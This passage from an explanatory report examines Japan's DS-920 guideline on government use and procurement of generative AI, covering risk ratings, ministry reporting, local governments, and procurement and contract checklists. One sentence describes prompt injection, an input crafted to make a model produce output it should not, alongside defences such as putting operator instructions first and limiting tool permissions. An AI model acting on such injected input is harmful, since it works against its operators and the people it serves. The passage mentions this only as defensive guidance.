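The result of the test is only a suggestion. The Digital Agency tells CAIOs to consider how people will use the system and not to apply the three questions mechanically. If a project looks high-risk, the CAIO reports it to the Advisory Board, considers its advice and makes the final decision. The Board can request a report on a project that the CAIO rated low-risk, but it can't overrule the rating.

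A high-risk rating does not prohibit a project either. It mainly leads to outside advice, because the Agency says it aims to help such projects go ahead with suitable safeguards if they could improve public administration.

One example of this advice concerns a chatbot that the National Tax Agency expects to introduce in 2028. A working group of the Advisory Board discussed the project, and the full board considered that discussion in January. One member, Yoshinaga, stressed the need to direct users to human staff. Another, Torisawa, warned that a chatbot might leave out one of the many special tax rules without stating anything false, and suggested briefing staff on points that users were likely to miss. The secretariat promised to pass the comments on, according to the Digital Agency's minutes. The minutes do not call the project high-risk, but any chatbot for the general public would be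 rated high-risk under the current test.

Naganuma, a member who had surveyed companies linked to the business federation Keidanren, raised the concern in March that leaving the final decision to each CAIO could lead to inconsistent ratings. The secretariat replied that there were still few high-risk cases and that its consultation desk was keeping differences between ministries from growing too large. The Digital Agency's minutes show that the secretariat put off more detailed criteria until there were more cases to learn from.

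Ministries can also adjust the safeguards to the project. A trial may not need all of them, while a high-risk system may need extra ones. The Digital Agency suggests that an internal tool for searching many documents might not need controls on harmful or false output. Leaving out the controls on false output is debatable, because a false search result can mislead an official as easily as anyone else.

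This flexibility is sensible for small projects, but it makes the rules harder to enforce. If a safeguard is missing, an auditor can't tell from that alone whether the ministry broke the rules or used its discretion.

### Systems outside the rules

DS-920 does not apply to systems that handle specially designated secrets, important economic security information or documents that the government classifies as secret. The first two categories have their own statutes, from 2013 and 2024. The exclusion also covers systems with information that is or could become sensitive because it concerns matters such as national security and public order.

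The last part of the exclusion is broad, and the Digital Agency sets out no procedure for deciding which systems fall under it. The exclusion could probably cover much police work, where an AI error might seriously affect someone's rights. DS-920 does not require a high-risk test, quarterly reports or incident reports to the Advisory Board for an excluded system.

DS-910, the Normative document for systems with sensitive information, was issued almost two years before version 1 of DS-920, so it predates the CAIOs and the reporting system. Unified supervision can also be lighter for sensitive systems, because the 2021 policy lets the Digital Agency and a ministry agree on what information the ministry will provide for a review if sharing it raises serious concerns.

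### What the ministries have reported

The Advisory Board's papers show that the ministries are reporting on their generative AI systems. All 25 ministries and agencies were using generative AI by the end of September 2025, and they listed 306 systems, according to the Digital Agency's *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026). By the end of December, the total had risen to 319, of which 282 were in use. CAIOs attended the March meeting as observers and took part in the liaison meeting, but neither the minutes nor the report summaries give the number of ministries that had appointed one.

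These figures date from before version 1 applied in full in April 2026. They show that ministries were following the reporting rules, but not whether they were assessing risks properly or putting the right safeguards in place.

The ministries reported no AI-specific incidents up to the end of December. This is weak evidence that the systems were safe, because ministries report their own incidents and only potentially serious ones count. Most of the systems were also simple. In 212 of the 282 in use, officials just typed instructions or uploaded files. As of August 2025, about half of the Digital Agency's own employees had also never entered a prompt in Gennai, the government's shared AI service.

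The Digital Agency withheld the pages on high-risk projects from both summaries, so the only public indication of their number is the secretariat's remark that there were few. The published figures suggest a rough minimum. Ten systems in the December report were for people outside government, including four for the general public. According to the Agency, version 1 rated even limited outside use as high-risk, so all ten should have received that rating if the ministries had applied the test strictly.

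The reports may also be too simple to show much about compliance. After the first round, the Digital Agency shortened the form to reduce the work for ministries. Ministries still report the number of incidents but no longer have to give details, and they can skip several questions about basic chat tools. In the December figures, 68 of the 319 entries were missing the system's output type, although some of these blanks may have been allowed.

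Torisawa told the March meeting that the information was not detailed enough to show what the government should do next, and asked for at least a rough description of each system and its purpose. The secretariat said it would keep considering what information to collect, particularly about how ministries used their systems and which models they chose.

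## What the rules mean for local governments, public agencies and suppliers

The duties in DS-920 fall on ministry officials. In a short passage on scope, the Digital Agency says it expects (*kitai suru*) independent administrative agencies and designated corporations to act in line with the guideline when they buy or use generative AI. It uses the same verb for local governments, but asks them only to consult the guideline as needed. The Agency does not address suppliers directly, so ministry officials have to pass the requirements on to them through specifications, contracts and supervision.

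The Agency used the same wording in version 1, so when it extended DS-920 to more kinds of AI in 2026, the rules still applied to the same kinds of organisation.

### Public agencies

Independent administrative agencies, such as the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, carry out government work outside the ministries. Designated corporations, such as the Japan Pension Service, are other public bodies that the government has named under the Basic Act on Cybersecurity. An AI error at the pension service could harm people as much as one at a ministry, so the weaker wording doesn't reflect a lower risk.

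A public agency that wants to follow DS-920 also has to adapt it. The Digital Agency wrote the reporting rules for the ministries' CAIOs and set up its consultation desk for questions from ministries. It doesn't explain whether a public agency should report a high-risk project through its parent ministry or handle it internally. The minister in charge could resolve this by including DS-920 in the agency's goals, but the guideline doesn't require it.

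### Why the wording for local governments is weak

Under the Local Autonomy Act, the national government can intervene in a local government's work only if a law, or a cabinet order made under a law, provides for it. A decision by the Executive Board is not enough. Ministers can give local governments technical advice, but national officials may not penalise a local government for ignoring it.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which handles relations with local governments, works within the same limits. In version 5.1, the current version of its digital plan for them, *自治体デジタル・トランスフォーメーション（DX）推進計画* (2026), the ministry states that everything in the plan about local governments' own work is technical advice under Article 245-4 of the act.

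The national government uses legislation when it wants to impose a duty on local governments. The 2021 act on standardising local government information systems requires the systems for 20 kinds of work, such as resident records and local taxes, to meet national standards, with a target date of the end of fiscal 2025. As of the end of October 2025, however, 743 of 1,788 local governments could not complete the move until fiscal 2026 or later because suppliers were short of capacity, according to the ministry. Those local governments are still required to move, whereas DS-920 places no such requirement on them.

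Parliament has since done something similar for cybersecurity, with a 2024 amendment to the Local Autonomy Act that requires local governments to have a cybersecurity policy from fiscal 2026. It has asked for much less on AI. The AI Promotion Act makes local governments responsible for drawing up their own AI measures to suit their area, not for following a national procurement rule.

### The ministry's part

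The internal affairs ministry helped draft version 1 of DS-920 and advises every local government, so it is the obvious channel for getting the guideline to them. On 9 October 2025 the Digital Agency presented the guideline at a meeting whose papers the ministry published. The audience was probably not local governments, because the meeting was almost certainly one held by the ministry's subcommittee on AI security. The Agency addresses "your subcommittee" in its slides and concentrates on security, and the ministry's subcommittee existed at the time, with plans for a guideline on technical defences.

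The Agency had come partly to get help. It told the subcommittee that the procurement checklist in DS-920 did not show in any detail which security techniques suppliers could use, and that it wanted to draw on the subcommittee's discussions. Version 2.0 of DS-920 includes examples from the ministry's finished guideline. Some concern prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts an input to make a model produce output it should not. The suggested defences include training the model to put the operator's instructions first and limiting what the software around it is allowed to do.

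In the AI section of its digital plan, the ministry refers local governments to its own December 2025 guidebook and the attached template for staff rules. It does not mention DS-920 there or in its advice on CAIOs, which is also softer than the rule for ministries. The ministry says a local government "could" appoint a CAIO, and that its chief information officer could hold both posts. It describes the job much as the Digital Agency does, but gives no source for the description. The AI section's only explicit link to the rules for ministries is a promise to keep local governments informed about the Advisory Board's meetings.

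Separate guidance makes sense because many local governments are small. In 189 municipalities, about 11 percent of all local governments, the offices for digital transformation and IT have one employee or none. An office that small can't realistically run the full DS-920 system of risk assessments, checklists and quarterly reports. The ministry instead encourages municipalities to share AI tools and specialists, with support from their prefecture. It also offsets 30 percent of the cost of introducing AI through a special tax allocation until fiscal 2029, except for the 20 standardised kinds of work. The plan does not make this money conditional on following DS-920.

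### Chiba Prefecture's rules

Chiba Prefecture issued its first rules on generative AI in June 2023, almost two years before DS-920. It rewrote them in February 2026 as version 4.0 of *生成AIの利用ガイドライン* (2026). In the revision history, the prefecture attributes the rewrite to the introduction of Microsoft Teams and the publication of the ministry's template. It does not cite DS-920, and its rules do not include a CAIO, a high-risk test or either of the two checklists.

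Chiba relies mainly on a list of approved services. Officials may use only these services, and must take a training course first. For each service, the prefecture sets out who may use it, for what work, and how sensitive the information they enter may be. For example, officials covered by the prefecture's Teams rules may enter some confidential information in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, but others may enter only non-confidential information. An official who discovers a harmful output reports it to the head of the section and the prefecture's digital promotion division.

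Some passages resemble DS-920. Chiba's four examples of AI incidents, including discriminatory output and a copyright holder's request to remove material, all appear in DS-920 in almost the same words. The text may have come from DS-920 through the ministry's template, but the resemblance alone can't establish that, and Chiba acknowledges only the ministry's influence. Chiba is one of about 1,800 local governments, and others may use DS-920 more directly.

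### The procurement checklist

Suppliers have less choice than local governments, at least if they want to sell to a ministry. The official planning a system uses the procurement checklist to decide what to demand from bidders. The annex to version 2.0 contains 33 requirements. Five concern the supplier's organisation, ten its development and operation work, and eighteen the functions of the AI system. They carry different weight:

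| Type | Number | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | In principle, always | The supplier can name the model and version it uses |
| Conditional | 7 | When the system meets a stated condition | Users can tell AI output from a human's words, if the system is open to the public |
| Optional | 6 | As a source of extra points in the evaluation of bids | The output suits Japanese language and culture |

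The annex also gives examples of how to meet each requirement and what evidence a supplier could provide. The supplier still proposes its own measures, and the planner judges whether they are good enough.

The requirement to limit harmful bias and unfair discrimination is basic only if the general public will use the system. This condition is too narrow, because a tool that helps officials sort applications could treat applicants unfairly even if they never use it themselves. The planner still has to test for bias before release and could add the requirement voluntarily, but the checklist doesn't prompt planners to demand it from the supplier of an internal system.

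Other requirements may be hard for suppliers to meet. The suggested measures on data quality include checking the original training data for bias and offensive content, but many suppliers build on another company's model and can rarely check the data used to train it. The Digital Agency partly recognises this problem, since it asks planners to obtain information about training data only within reason.

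The paperwork is a burden too, especially for small companies. In the October 2025 slides, the Agency raised the idea of matching its requirements to standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, so that suppliers would have less to explain. The checklist in version 2.0 matches the requirements to the templates in DS-120 but not to that standard. The Agency does ask planners to give start-ups credit when evaluating bids, and to consider buying through its Digital Marketplace, which is meant to make it easier for smaller companies to sell to the government.

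### From requirement to contract

A requirement binds a supplier once it is part of the contract. Planners have a second checklist for writing requirements into the contract, which covers matters such as who owns the output and what the supplier may do with the ministry's data. The Agency warns that a supplier may be free to use officials' prompts however it likes if the contract doesn't mention them. It therefore recommends a clause that forbids using the prompts beyond their intended purpose and states whether the supplier may train a model on them.

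Requirement 7 in the procurement checklist shows how the two checklists fit together. It requires the supplier to take steps to meet the system's "expected quality". If a ministry wants a chatbot that answers officials' questions from internal manuals, the suggested measures include setting a standard for the answers and measuring the chatbot against it, running several test cases, and checking that its search function finds the right passages.

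The planner then writes the requirement into the specification. The checklist points to the DS-120 template's sections on testing and maintenance, so the planner might list questions that the chatbot must answer correctly before the ministry accepts it.

Item 5 of the contract checklist makes this a duty to carry out, or complete, the work needed to reach the expected quality. The ministry can specify in the contract either the quality level or only the work the supplier must do to achieve it. The Agency cautions that a supplier often can't guarantee a fixed level of accuracy, because accuracy depends partly on the underlying model and its training data. For that part of the system, the Agency recommends a contract for technical help to improve the results. The supplier can still promise specific deliverables, such as test scenarios and a set of standing instructions for the model with an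 agreed structure and length.

The planner checks the quality again before release. The officials who run the chatbot then keep monitoring it, and they test it again before users receive a major model update.

The requirement can therefore become weaker when it is written into the contract, where a demand for quality may become a duty to test and improve. If the chatbot later gives wrong answers, a supplier that did all the agreed work may not have broken the contract. This is probably unavoidable with current models, but it leaves much of the risk with the ministry and makes the ministry's own tests before release very important.

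The checklists have the least effect when a ministry accepts a service's standard terms. The planner can't add requirements to those terms, and can only check whether the ministry needs extra requirements and whether the terms conflict with the checklists. If the ministry needs more, the Agency tells the planner to consider an individual contract. A large AI company that sells only on its own terms could refuse, and the ministry would then have to find another supplier or go without.

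### The cloud security register

A supplier of cloud services usually has to pass a separate security check. The government keeps a register of cloud services it has assessed under the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP). If a generative AI system runs in the cloud and handles confidential information, the ministry should in principle choose a service from the register. It must also apply DS-920, because ISMAP does not cover the risks specific to generative AI.

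Version 1 left suppliers and ministries unsure how the register applied to AI models that run on someone else's cloud platform. The Digital Agency received many questions about this, including in the public consultation, according to its October 2025 slides. It answered them in version 2.0. If a cloud company has registered its AI development platform and applies its security controls to the data a model handles, the resulting AI service normally counts as meeting the ISMAP security requirements. The company doesn't have to register each model separately.

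This makes it easier for a cloud company to offer new models as they come out. It also means two models on the same registered platform can differ greatly in accuracy or bias, so the ministry still has to assess the model itself.
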